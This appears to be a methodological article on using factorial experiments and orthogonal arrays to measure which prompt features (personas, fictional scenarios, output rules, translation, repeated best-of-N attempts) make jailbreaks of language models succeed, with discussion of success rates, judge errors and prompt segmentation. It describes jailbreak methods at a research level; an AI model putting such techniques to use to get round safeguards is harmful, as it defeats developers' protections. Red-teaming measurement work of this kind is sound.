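# Using orthogonal arrays to find which prompt features make jailbreaks succeed

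## Jailbreak tests and the basic terms of factorial experiments

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI language model to comply with a request that its developer has tried to make it refuse. Most jailbreak prompts combine several features, such as a persona for the model to adopt, a fictional scenario around the request, or rules about the form of the answer. When such a prompt works, that result alone isn't enough to tell which features mattered. Agricultural and industrial researchers had the same problem with fertilisers and machine settings, and they addressed it with factorial experiments, which vary several things at once according to a plan. An orthogonal array is one such plan, which uses only a balanced subset of the possible combinations.

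### How a test produces a success rate

Developers and outside testers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find out how it misbehaves. Red teams used to report mainly what they had found. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that they increasingly also report how often an attack works.

To get such a number, the tester starts with a request, which is a harmful question or task, usually from a benchmark (a fixed collection of test items). The attack turns the request into a prompt, for instance by wrapping it in a story. The model under test returns a response, which depends on the prompt and on the model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge then scores the response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a program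 that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Each scored response is one trial. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials scored as successes or, in some studies that allow several attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one success.

Testers use these rates mostly to rank models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security startup Gray Swan, lists the chance that one jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds against each of 54 models. The figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

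A developer who has to repair a model needs to know which prompt features make jailbreaks succeed, not just a rank. If fictional scenarios account for most of the successes, the developer can add them to the safety training or aim a filter at them, and leave harmless personas alone. Knowing the feature also helps to predict whether an attack on one model will transfer to another. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Anyone could test that by trying the old prompt. Predicting whether a reworded version will work is harder, and it helps to know which part of the original the model was responding to.

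Knowing which prompt features make jailbreaks succeed also helps when comparing models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and found that two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each broke for under $300. Two models can break at a similar price for different reasons. If one breaks because of personas and the other because of output rules, a fix for the first would do little for the second.

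### Two features and four success rates

In the vocabulary of experimental design, a factor is a feature that the experimenter sets deliberately, and its levels are the settings it can take, here absent and present. A run is one combination of levels. Suppose a tester studies two factors, a persona and a fictional scenario. There are four runs. The tester tries each of them on the same 100 requests and collects one response per request, 400 trials in all. The success rates in this table are invented:

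| | Scenario absent | Scenario present |
|---|---|---|
| Persona absent | 5% | 9% |
| Persona present | 7% | 47% |

Without the scenario, adding the persona raises the success rate from 5% to 7%, a gain of 2 percentage points. With the scenario in place the same persona raises it from 9% to 47%, a gain of 38. The main effect of the persona is the average of the two gains:

(2 + 38) / 2 = 20 points.

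The scenario adds 4 points without the persona and 40 points with it, so its main effect is (4 + 40) / 2 = 22 points.

An interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. Its usual measure is half the difference between the two gains:

(38 − 2) / 2 = 18 points.

Starting from the scenario also gives (40 − 4) / 2 = 18. An interaction of zero means each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. A positive interaction means the features strengthen each other, and a negative one means they overlap or interfere with each other.

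In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) called the half in the definition of the interaction a convention and gave two reasons for it. The interaction then has the same precision as the main effects, and adding it to the main effect or subtracting it gives the separate gains (20 + 18 = 38 and 20 − 18 = 2). Frank Yates was a statistician at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, and his example was a crop of peas. Nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 units on plots without potash and by 19.6 on plots with it, so the main effect was 33.7 and the interaction was −14.1.

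A tester who changed one feature at a time, starting from the bare request, would have tried the persona alone (+2 points) and the scenario alone (+4 points). The tester would have predicted a success rate of 5 + 2 + 4 = 11% for the two together, and probably dropped both as minor. The actual rate in the table is 47%. Starting from the complete prompt and removing one feature at a time is also misleading. Removing the persona lowers the success rate by 38 points and removing the scenario lowers it by 40, for a total of 78 points, although the complete prompt succeeds only 47% of the time. Both procedures measure real differences, but each measures them against a single background and omits one of the four runs.

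Yates illustrated the point with a quarrel between two imaginary experimenters. One spends three years testing fertilisers on a single crop variety, and the other then announces that a different variety is better. The fertiliser results may still hold for the new variety, but nobody has tested that.

In real jailbreak tests, the effect of a persona can depend on the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports attacks on models that had first been given a persona. On Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, a conscientious persona raised the success rate by 4 points under one automated attack and by 56 points under another, but did not raise it under a third. A tester who used only the third attack would have concluded that the persona was harmless. For the same reason, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compares the effect of adding a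 scenario to a prompt with and without a persona.

Interactions can also be negative. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) switched four optional components of a question-answering system on and off in all 16 combinations. One component added 0.51 to the quality score when a second was off and 0.27 when the second was on. The interaction is half the difference, or −0.12. It is probably negative because the two components partly correct the same weaknesses.

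Not every study uses these definitions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varies format, persona and urgency in programming prompts, measures each "main effect" by changing one factor at a time from a baseline, and calculates the interaction by subtracting their sum from the combined effect. By that method, the persona in the table above has a main effect of 2 points instead of 20, and the interaction is 47 − 11 = 36 points instead of 18. With three factors, the remainder also combines all the two-factor interactions with the three-factor one. Readers who compare published effects need to check which definitions each study uses.

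A factorial plan also needs fewer trials than a one-at-a-time plan. In the 400-trial experiment, every trial counts towards both main effects, so the persona's and the scenario's are each estimated by comparing 200 trials with 200. A one-at-a-time plan with 200 trials each for the bare request, the persona and the scenario would need 600 trials, and would still not test the persona and scenario together.

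Medical researchers have used factorial trials to make the same saving. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither, and used every patient to estimate the effects of both treatments. The investigators assumed that the two treatments did not interact. When factors do interact, the average effect can differ from the effect in every actual case. In the invented table, the persona adds 20 points on average, but it adds 2 points to some prompts and 38 to the others. The tester should then report the 2 and the 38 separately. Each is based on half the trials, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.4 times that of the average.

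### How the combinations multiply

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of levels. Each additional on/off factor doubles the number of runs, so three factors need 8 runs and seven need 2⁷ = 128. If the tester tries every run on 100 requests, seven factors require 12,800 trials, and each trial involves generating a response and judging it.

A fractional factorial experiment runs a chosen subset of the possible combinations of levels. An orthogonal array makes this subset balanced. If the array has strength *t*, every combination of levels appears equally often in any *t* columns of the table of runs. An astronomy paper, *The role of stellar model input in correcting the asteroseismic scaling relations* (2025), had seven factors with two levels each and used an array of 32 runs instead of all 128. For any two of these factors, each of the four combinations of levels appears in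 8 of the 32 runs.

"Few runs" means few combinations. It need not mean few calls to the model, as four possible plans for seven factors show:

| Plan | Runs | Requests per run | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 128 | 100 | 12,800 |
| Full factorial, fewer requests | 128 | 25 | 3,200 |
| Orthogonal array | 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Orthogonal array, more requests | 32 | 400 | 12,800 |

In both 3,200-trial plans, each main effect is estimated by comparing 1,600 trials with the other 1,600. If all trials are equally informative, the array estimates main effects no more precisely than the full factorial with few trials per combination, and it provides less information about interactions.

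An orthogonal array reduces the number of combinations to test, and the work this saves differs a great deal between fields. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained a small language model twice for each combination of five switches it tested, to gauge chance variation. Choosing 16 of the 32 possible combinations cut the core experiment from 64 training runs to 32. In a jailbreak test, getting the model's response often takes little effort by comparison with preparing the prompts. Someone has to write each combination as a coherent prompt and check that it contains the intended features and no others. Testing 32 combinations instead of 128 reduces this work. A tester who can assemble prompts automatically from tested parts has much less reason to leave combinations out.

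### History

Factorial experiments come from farming. On a barley field that Rothamsted laid out in 1852, strips of mineral fertiliser already crossed strips of nitrogen fertiliser, so that every combination occurred somewhere. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for the practice in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), where he rejected the maxim that one should ask nature a single question at a time and recommended "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Yates worked out much of the arithmetic in the 1930s. David Finney introduced fractional factorials in 1945, according to Lin and Stufken's review *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025). The statistician C. R. Rao developed the general theory of orthogonal arrays between 1946 and 1949. He still called them "arrays of strength d" in *On a Class of Arrangements*, and the present name dates from 1950. In 1946 Robin Plackett and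 J. P. Burman, of the British Ministry of Supply, published designs that can test eleven two-level factors in twelve runs if the experimenter is willing to neglect interactions. George Box and J. Stuart Hunter introduced resolution in 1961 to grade how badly a fractional design mixes up its effects. By then the engineer Genichi Taguchi was promoting orthogonal arrays in Japanese industry. American manufacturers adopted his methods later; *Quality Control, Robust Design and the Taguchi Method* (1989) dates an 18-run experiment on chip fabrication at AT&T Bell Laboratories to 1980.

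### What the method assumes

The arithmetic above works on any table of success rates, but interpreting its results as the effects of prompt features requires four assumptions. Each of them may not hold in jailbreak tests.

1. The experimenter can set the levels independently, so that switching one factor leaves the others as they were. A farmer can add potash without adding nitrogen. A persona who is a character in a novel brings some fiction along, even in a run whose scenario is supposed to be absent.

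2. Higher-order interactions, those among three or more factors, are small. A full factorial can measure them, but a fraction generally has to take some of them on trust, because each effect in a fraction has aliases, other effects that the same data cannot tell apart from it. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) held that with five or more factors an experimenter may often ignore the possibility that such interactions matter. The smallest arrays require more, since in them even two-factor interactions have to be small. Yates thought it more reasonable to treat factors as independent in manufacturing than in biology, where he called such assumptions unsatisfactory. In the question-answering system with four components, no three-factor or four-factor interaction was distinguishable from zero. That is mildly encouraging, though nobody had built those components to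 defeat a safeguard.

3. Errors are independent, which means that chance pushes each trial up or down separately. Yates saw the danger in the old barley field, where all four plots with one fertiliser did better than all four plots without nitrogen. The plots lay in strips, and a slope in the soil's fertility could have produced the same result, so the four comparisons amounted to much less than four pieces of evidence. Trials that share a request or a wording resemble plots that share a strip.

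4. No trial influences another. The tester can come close to this by opening a new conversation for every prompt and fixing the list of prompts in advance. An attacker who picks the next prompt after reading the last answer breaks the assumption outright.

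## Fixing the outcome: requests, number of attempts and the judge

In the invented table above, the persona raised the success rate by 20 points on average. That rate was measured on 100 particular requests, each tried once per run and scored by one judge. With other requests, more attempts or a different judge, the same persona on the same model might add 3 points, or nothing. The tester therefore has to fix all three before choosing any factors.

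### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues liken a success rate to a survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one, doctors care about these rates mainly as a guide to how future patients will do. The observed rates estimate two population quantities, and "the new treatment is better" is a claim about those quantities. In a jailbreak test, the population quantity depends on the criteria for success, the distribution of requests an attacker might want answered, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker can see and how many times they may try.

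On this account, comparing two rates makes sense only under two conditions. First, the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients took part. Second, each rate must measure its own quantity accurately, which is measurement validity.

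Some published comparisons fail the first condition. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for a method that varies the model's settings, compared with 31% for an established method that searches for a string to append to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses per request, and the 31% from a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so much of the gap could come from the number of responses alone.

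A factorial experiment avoids most of this, because every run uses the same requests and the same number of attempts. The way a factor is defined can still create a mismatch. If "translated" means that the tester tries four languages and keeps the best answer, the translated runs get four attempts and the others get one.

The choice of requests also affects the measured effects. In one benchmark of 160 requests, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in its "political activities" category with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. Requests that succeed without an attack dilute the effect of every feature. If 30 of 100 requests succeed in every run, a feature that adds 20 percentage points on the other 70 appears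 to add 14 overall. Requests that the model refuses in every run also dilute the effect. It helps to try the requests without an attack first and remove those that aren't violations. A tester can also keep only requests of middling difficulty, where the success rate can rise or fall, but the measured effect then applies only to such requests.

### How the number of attempts changes an effect

Besides the share of trials that succeed and the share of requests with at least one success, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists a third success rate in current use, the share of requests on which at least one of several attack variants succeeds. If the variants are the array's runs, this rate is useless for comparing features because it combines the results of all the runs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a prompt as successful only if it passes repeated evaluations. Under that rule,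 the success rate can drop sharply as the number of evaluations rises from 1 to 10.

The "at least one success" rule is the one that most distorts effects. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Take a feature that raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.10:

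| Attempts per request | Feature absent | Feature present | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 40.1% | 65.1% | 25.0 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0.6 points |

The effect peaks at about 26 points with 13 attempts, then shrinks because with more attempts almost every request succeeds, with or without the feature. The model's response to the feature is the same in every row.

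Interactions can even change sign. Here are the four success rates from the persona and scenario example, recalculated on the assumption that every request in a run has the same *p*:

| Attempts per request | Neither | Scenario only | Persona only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 47.0% | +18.0 points |
| 10 | 40.1% | 61.1% | 51.6% | 99.8% | +13.6 points |
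| 50 | 92.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 100.0% | −2.1 points |

A tester who allowed 50 attempts would report that the persona adds 3 points and that its effect overlaps slightly with the scenario's. With one attempt, the persona and the scenario greatly strengthen each other's effects.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula predicts average success rates poorly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every case had the same *p* of 0.047, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some cases being much harder than others would explain the shortfall at a hundred attempts, but so would attempts that tend to fail together.

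When some requests are harder than others, the number of attempts can also change which of two features has the larger effect. Suppose a jailbreak has a 10% chance per attempt on half the requests and no chance on the other half, for an average of 5%. One feature doubles the chance on the easy half. This adds 5 points to the average success rate at one attempt but almost nothing at a hundred, because nearly all the easy requests would succeed by then anyway. Another feature gives the hard half a 1% chance per attempt. This adds half a point at one attempt, which most experiments would miss, and about 32 points at a hundred.

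In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the effect of temperature depended on the number of attempts. They collected 49 responses from each of two Llama 2 chat models to each of the 100 requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark, under each of 49 settings of temperature and related controls. They later added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. On the larger model, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose substantially with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and 49 attempts are enough to turn a small chance into a likely success. On the smaller model, the single-response success rate also rose noticeably.

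Simply repeating a request can work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. On another set of 160 requests, the same researchers sent each request, with no jailbreak added, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at temperature 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model and most had scored below 60%, although under a different judge.

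Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made repetition into an attack of its own. Their program randomly altered the letters and capitals of a request and resubmitted it until something worked, up to 10,000 times. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of that year, one unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of 159 requests. With 100 altered attempts the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. The curve roughly followed a power law,

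−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 attempts the researchers could predict the text success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. Prompts that had succeeded once did so again only about 20% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence about the prompt that produced it.

The power law looked odd because the formula above predicts much faster, exponential progress. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that each individual request does follow the formula. The slower curve appears only in the average across requests, because a small number of very hard ones take many attempts to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*,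 used this to forecast success rates at larger numbers of attempts by fitting a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the requests' individual chances of success. With 100 attempts per request, their best estimator predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 points on average. Putting each request's observed rate straight into the formula missed by 12.0 points, largely because a request with no success in its first 100 attempts is then treated as having no chance of ever succeeding.

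*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its analysis, the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, and the faster growth that some researchers see at very large *N* may only reflect the small number of requests in their benchmarks. For a study of prompt features, the dispute matters only if the tester extrapolates beyond the attempts made, which is easy to avoid by collecting more attempts.

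Rankings of whole attacks also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues report that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random text alteration did worse than a trained suffix generator with one attempt but better with 15. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that a method based on repeated rewriting led a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%, but trailed it by 16% to 66% after they revised the attempt limits. They also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

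The average over single attempts is usually the better main outcome for attributing success to features, since its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The tester should still save every attempt, so that they can also calculate the "at least one" rate from the same data. If a request succeeded *c* times in *m* attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in *n* of them is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *n*)/C(*m*, *n*), where C(*m*, *n*) is the number of ways to pick *n* attempts from *m*. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for 5 attempts is 45%. A developer worried about an attacker who tries a hundred times should also look at how the features affect the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, though this calculation still applies only to an attacker who learns nothing between attempts.

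### How judge errors change an effect

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. The rate the tester sees is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true success rate of 30% appears as 30.5% and one of 50% as 47.5%, so a true effect of 20 points appears as 17. When the judge's error rates are the same in every run, all effects shrink by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1 (here 0.85), and their order doesn't change.

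Judge errors that vary with a factor distort the results more. Suppose a scenario has no effect and the true rate is 30% with or without it, but the judge is less accurate on fiction and its specificity drops to 0.80 when the scenario is present. The observed rate rises from 30.5% to 0.90 × 30 + 0.20 × 70 = 41%, so the scenario seems to add 10.5 points. If specificity dropped only when a persona and a scenario were both present, the error would add about 5 points to each main effect and create a spurious interaction of about 5 points. Running more trials would narrow the confidence intervals around these wrong estimates without correcting them.

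A specificity of 0.80 is plausible. *JailMeter* (2026) ran eight published evaluation methods on the same responses and found large differences between them. One method was right 80.3% of the time, but only 53% of the responses it marked as successes were actual successes. With its sensitivity of 85%, these figures imply a specificity of about 0.79. Overall accuracy can also hide differences in the judge's errors between runs. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 60% and 46%.

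*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the framing of a response sways judges. On 596 responses labelled by people, three general-purpose language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the true successes. Gao then added harmless framing around the harmful text without changing the text itself, which reversed each of these judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of this. Personas, scenarios and output rules all change how a response is framed, so a study of prompt features should expect these errors.

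Nguyen and colleagues scored several attacks with three judges. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that follows a written rubric. These are the results for 50 requests on each of three small models, with the effects calculated from the published rates:

| | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
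|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Effect of the scenario | +53.3 points | −1.3 points | +29.3 points |
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Effect of translation | +83.3 points | +61.3 points | −5.3 points |

Translation had an unfair advantage, since the researchers tried four languages and kept the best response. The scenario and the bare request each got one response, but the scenario's effect is still large, moderate or absent depending on the judge. The judges partly disagree about what counts as success, so the table alone isn't enough to tell which is right. For translation, the responses themselves help show this, since 31 of 50 final responses from one model merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching is an especially bad choice if one factor is an output rule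 forbidding apologies or refusal phrases, because the rule then changes the score directly.

Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of marking at least one of 50 failed attempts as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unchanged request 100 times, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric 50%. One person's informal reading gave about 42%. To catch false positives, Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response by hand.

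### Choosing between yes-or-no and graded scores

Researchers who score jailbreaks as either successes or failures set different thresholds for success. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer. Hughes and colleagues accept relevant information even if it is incomplete, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts responses that people labelled "partially successful" as successes. A prompt feature that turns refusals into partial answers therefore raises the measured success rate only under the two looser rules.

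A graded score keeps the difference between a partial and a complete answer. The rubric in the table above comes from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

(specificity rating + convincingness rating − 2) / 8.

Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Two ratings of 3 give a score of exactly 0.5, which is a failure, but raising one of them to 4 gives 0.625, which is a success. Going from two 4s to two 5s adds twice as much to the score, but both pairs count as successes.

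In practice the choice may matter less than this suggests. In their results the average score and the share above 0.5 never differed by more than about 5 points for any attack and model, and usually differed by less than 2. That suggests most of the judge's scores were near the two ends of the scale. Graded scores also reflect style. In a separate test of general answer quality, rewriting answers in a fearful tone, with the information meant to stay the same, lowered three models' ratings by between 0.4 and 2.0 points out of 10. A persona that changes the tone of the answers could affect scores in a similar way.

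A sensible default is a yes-or-no main outcome, with the threshold written down before the first trial, and a graded score recorded alongside it. The graded score is useful when nearly every response falls on one side of the threshold. Refusal and quality should be scored separately, because a feature can make the model refuse less but answer worse, and a combined average would hide both changes.

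### Checking the judge at each factor level

Gao recommends that researchers report a judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that are real) and its sensitivity on responses labelled by people. Specificity is more useful than precision for comparing runs, because precision changes with the success rate even if the judge stays the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 89% when the true success rate is 30%, and 49% when it is 5%.

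The tester needs these figures separately for each level of each factor, and a balanced design reduces the labelling this requires. If people label equal numbers of responses from every run until they have found 200 true failures, each two-level factor will have roughly 100 failures at each level. A drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.80 would then stand out, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. With 20 failures at each level, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the tester could easily miss the drop. The labelled sample has to include responses that the judge marked as failures, or the tester can't find the successes that the judge missed. As far as the text allows, the people labelling should not know which run a response came from. The tester should also count responses that an automated judge refuses to score, since they may cluster in the runs with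 the most harmful answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a judge model without safety training to reduce such refusals.

If the error rates do differ, the tester can correct each level with its own figures:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example of the useless scenario, the correction gives (30.5 − 5) / 0.85 = 30% without the scenario and (41 − 20) / 0.70 = 30% with it, so the false effect disappears. But the correction also magnifies chance error, by a factor of 1.4 where the divisor is 0.70, and adds uncertainty from the judge's error rates. When the divisor is much smaller than 0.70, improving the judge helps more than improving the correction.

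## Turning prompt features into factors that can be set separately

After fixing the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, the tester can choose which prompt features to vary. People usually describe a jailbreak's features after reading it, noting for example that it contains a persona or sounds official. Turning such a feature into a factor mostly means editing prompts so that the tester can change it without changing the others. If a factor changes two things at once, later analysis can rarely separate their effects.

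### Cutting the prompt into segments

Testers can find candidate features in existing jailbreak prompts, then decide whether to vary each feature, hold it constant or only record it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) compiled a similar list for the instructions that red-teamers receive. They reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, worked examples and definitions of harm.

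Next, the tester writes each feature as a piece of text that they can remove or replace, and fixes the order of the pieces. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* divides each of its four prompt templates into three segments. The persona and its assignment come before the request, the scenario surrounds the request, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions follows it. Removing a segment also removes its formatting, including the quotation marks that the scenario puts around the request. The request and the wording and order of the remaining segments stay the same.

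An effect measured this way applies to the whole segment. If the suffix turns out to matter, the tester can't tell whether the rules or the output instructions caused the effect. A tester who needs to know has to split the suffix into two factors before starting.

Changing the level of some factors replaces text instead of removing it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) used two versions of each series of twelve prompts. Both asked for the same information, but one stated a benign intent and the other a malicious one. With nine scenario variants, there were 216 prompts in total. Neither version counts as "absent", because a prompt with no stated intent would be a third level.

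A first draft of a factor table might look like this:

| Factor | Low level | High level | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | No text | A role and its background | Implied expertise; some fiction |
| Scenario | No text | A fictional setting around the request | The grammar of the request |
| Stated purpose | No text | One sentence giving a benign reason | An implied persona |
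| Output rule | No text | A required format | Length of the answer; what the prompt asks for |

The last column takes the most work. The request should be the same string in every run, which a short program can check, but an output rule can change what is being requested without changing that string. A rule that requires a general overview turns a request for usable instructions into a request for an explanation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewriting refused requests in this way is enough to remove refusals. The paper studies a persuasion technique in which a large request precedes a smaller one. On Claude Opus 5, the technique gained 36.5 percentage points on questions that called for a verdict and lost 13.3 points on requests from benchmarks, a reversal the paper attributes to what the smaller request asked for.

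A persona's wording can also describe the behavior being measured. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether models reproduce classic psychological effects such as conformity, and gave some of them a persona that "values group harmony highly". The paper acknowledges that this wording overlaps with several of the outcomes, so the model may simply have been following an instruction. A jailbreak persona described as someone who never refuses has the same flaw, so the instruction never to refuse should be a separate factor.

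Restrictions on the answer should also be a separate factor. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse harmless tasks more often when the prompt didn't force them to answer. On a task about offensive language, Llama-2-13B refused 74% of the time under the least restrictive wording. If a persona segment also tells the model to reply with a single word, the persona's measured effect includes the effect of that rule.

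Some differences between prompts lie outside the text that the tester is editing. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* first compared bare requests that had a standard system message (a background instruction that precedes the user's message) with roleplay prompts that had none. For the Llama and Qwen models, those comparisons measured the combined effect of the roleplay and the missing system message. Only Gemma was unaffected, because it accepts no system message. The later factorial experiment held the system message fixed.

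### Length, position and filler text

The simplest definition of an "absent" feature is that the prompt contains nothing in its place. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses this definition for requests to cite sources, with the bare question as the reference condition. The paper notes that its comparisons therefore contrast asking for something with asking for nothing. In a jailbreak test with the same definition, the measured effect of a persona includes the effect of adding any extra paragraph to the prompt.

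Extra text can shift a model's internal state even when the text is random. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared bare prompts with prompts that included worked examples and were five to eight times as long, and measured how far the longer prompts shifted each model's internal state. In the twelve models for which the paper gives figures, random text of the same length produced between 11% and 79% of that shift. The shift that remained after subtracting the random-text shift predicted whether the examples improved accuracy, while the total shift did not. That correlation rests on ten models and weakens noticeably when one of them is removed.

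Those are measurements of a model's internals. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals after padding tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. The changes began at roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, far beyond the length of a typical persona. Adding a hundred words may therefore have very little effect, but the direction of any effect is hard to predict.

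The obvious control is a filler, a harmless text of the same length in the same place. Fillers have effects of their own, however:

- With 200,000 tokens or fewer of padding after the task, Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction and worst when it consisted of other task descriptions.
- *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) varied the filler tiles in an image-based attack. Noise and unrelated photographs gave similar success rates, and pictures relevant to the request gave a higher one. The three sets also differed in visual complexity and origin, so relevance may not be the whole explanation.
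- *Rift* (2026) compared a measure of a model's internal activity under honest prompts and under longer prompts that told it to lie. Padding the honest prompts with a repeated neutral word raised the measure from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the 0.238 for lying.

Ovcharov notes that random text differs from real examples in vocabulary and syntax as well as meaning. A coherent paragraph about an everyday subject is probably a better filler for a persona than random words, since it at least resembles something a user might write.

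With three levels, the tester can separate the effect of adding text from the effect of the persona itself. Suppose the success rate is 5% with no text, 8% with a filler paragraph and 30% with a persona. Adding a paragraph then accounts for 3 points of the increase, and the persona content accounts for the other 22. But giving every factor a third level makes the experiment much larger. It's usually enough to define "absent" as no text in the main experiment, and to test a filler afterwards for the features with large effects.

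Output rules raise a similar problem because they can change the length of the answer. A rule that requires ten numbered points gives the judge more text in which to find something harmful. A longer answer also has more room for citations, so *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* includes a condition that asks for an answer of similar length but doesn't mention citations. A tester could likewise ask for a long answer without the numbered points.

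Position is harder to control. Removing an early segment moves everything after it closer to the start, and adding a filler to prevent this brings back the filler's own effects. Keeping the segments in a fixed order at least prevents other changes in position. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding after the task degraded two models' performance faster than padding before it, so if a persona comes before the request in some runs and after it in others, the tester should record the difference. A tester who wants to study position should make it part of a factor.

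### Levels that clash and features without a segment

A persona's position can only vary in runs that include a persona. If "persona present" and "persona after the request" were separate on/off factors, the two combinations without a persona would produce identical runs under different labels. A single factor with three levels (absent, before the request, after the request) avoids this.

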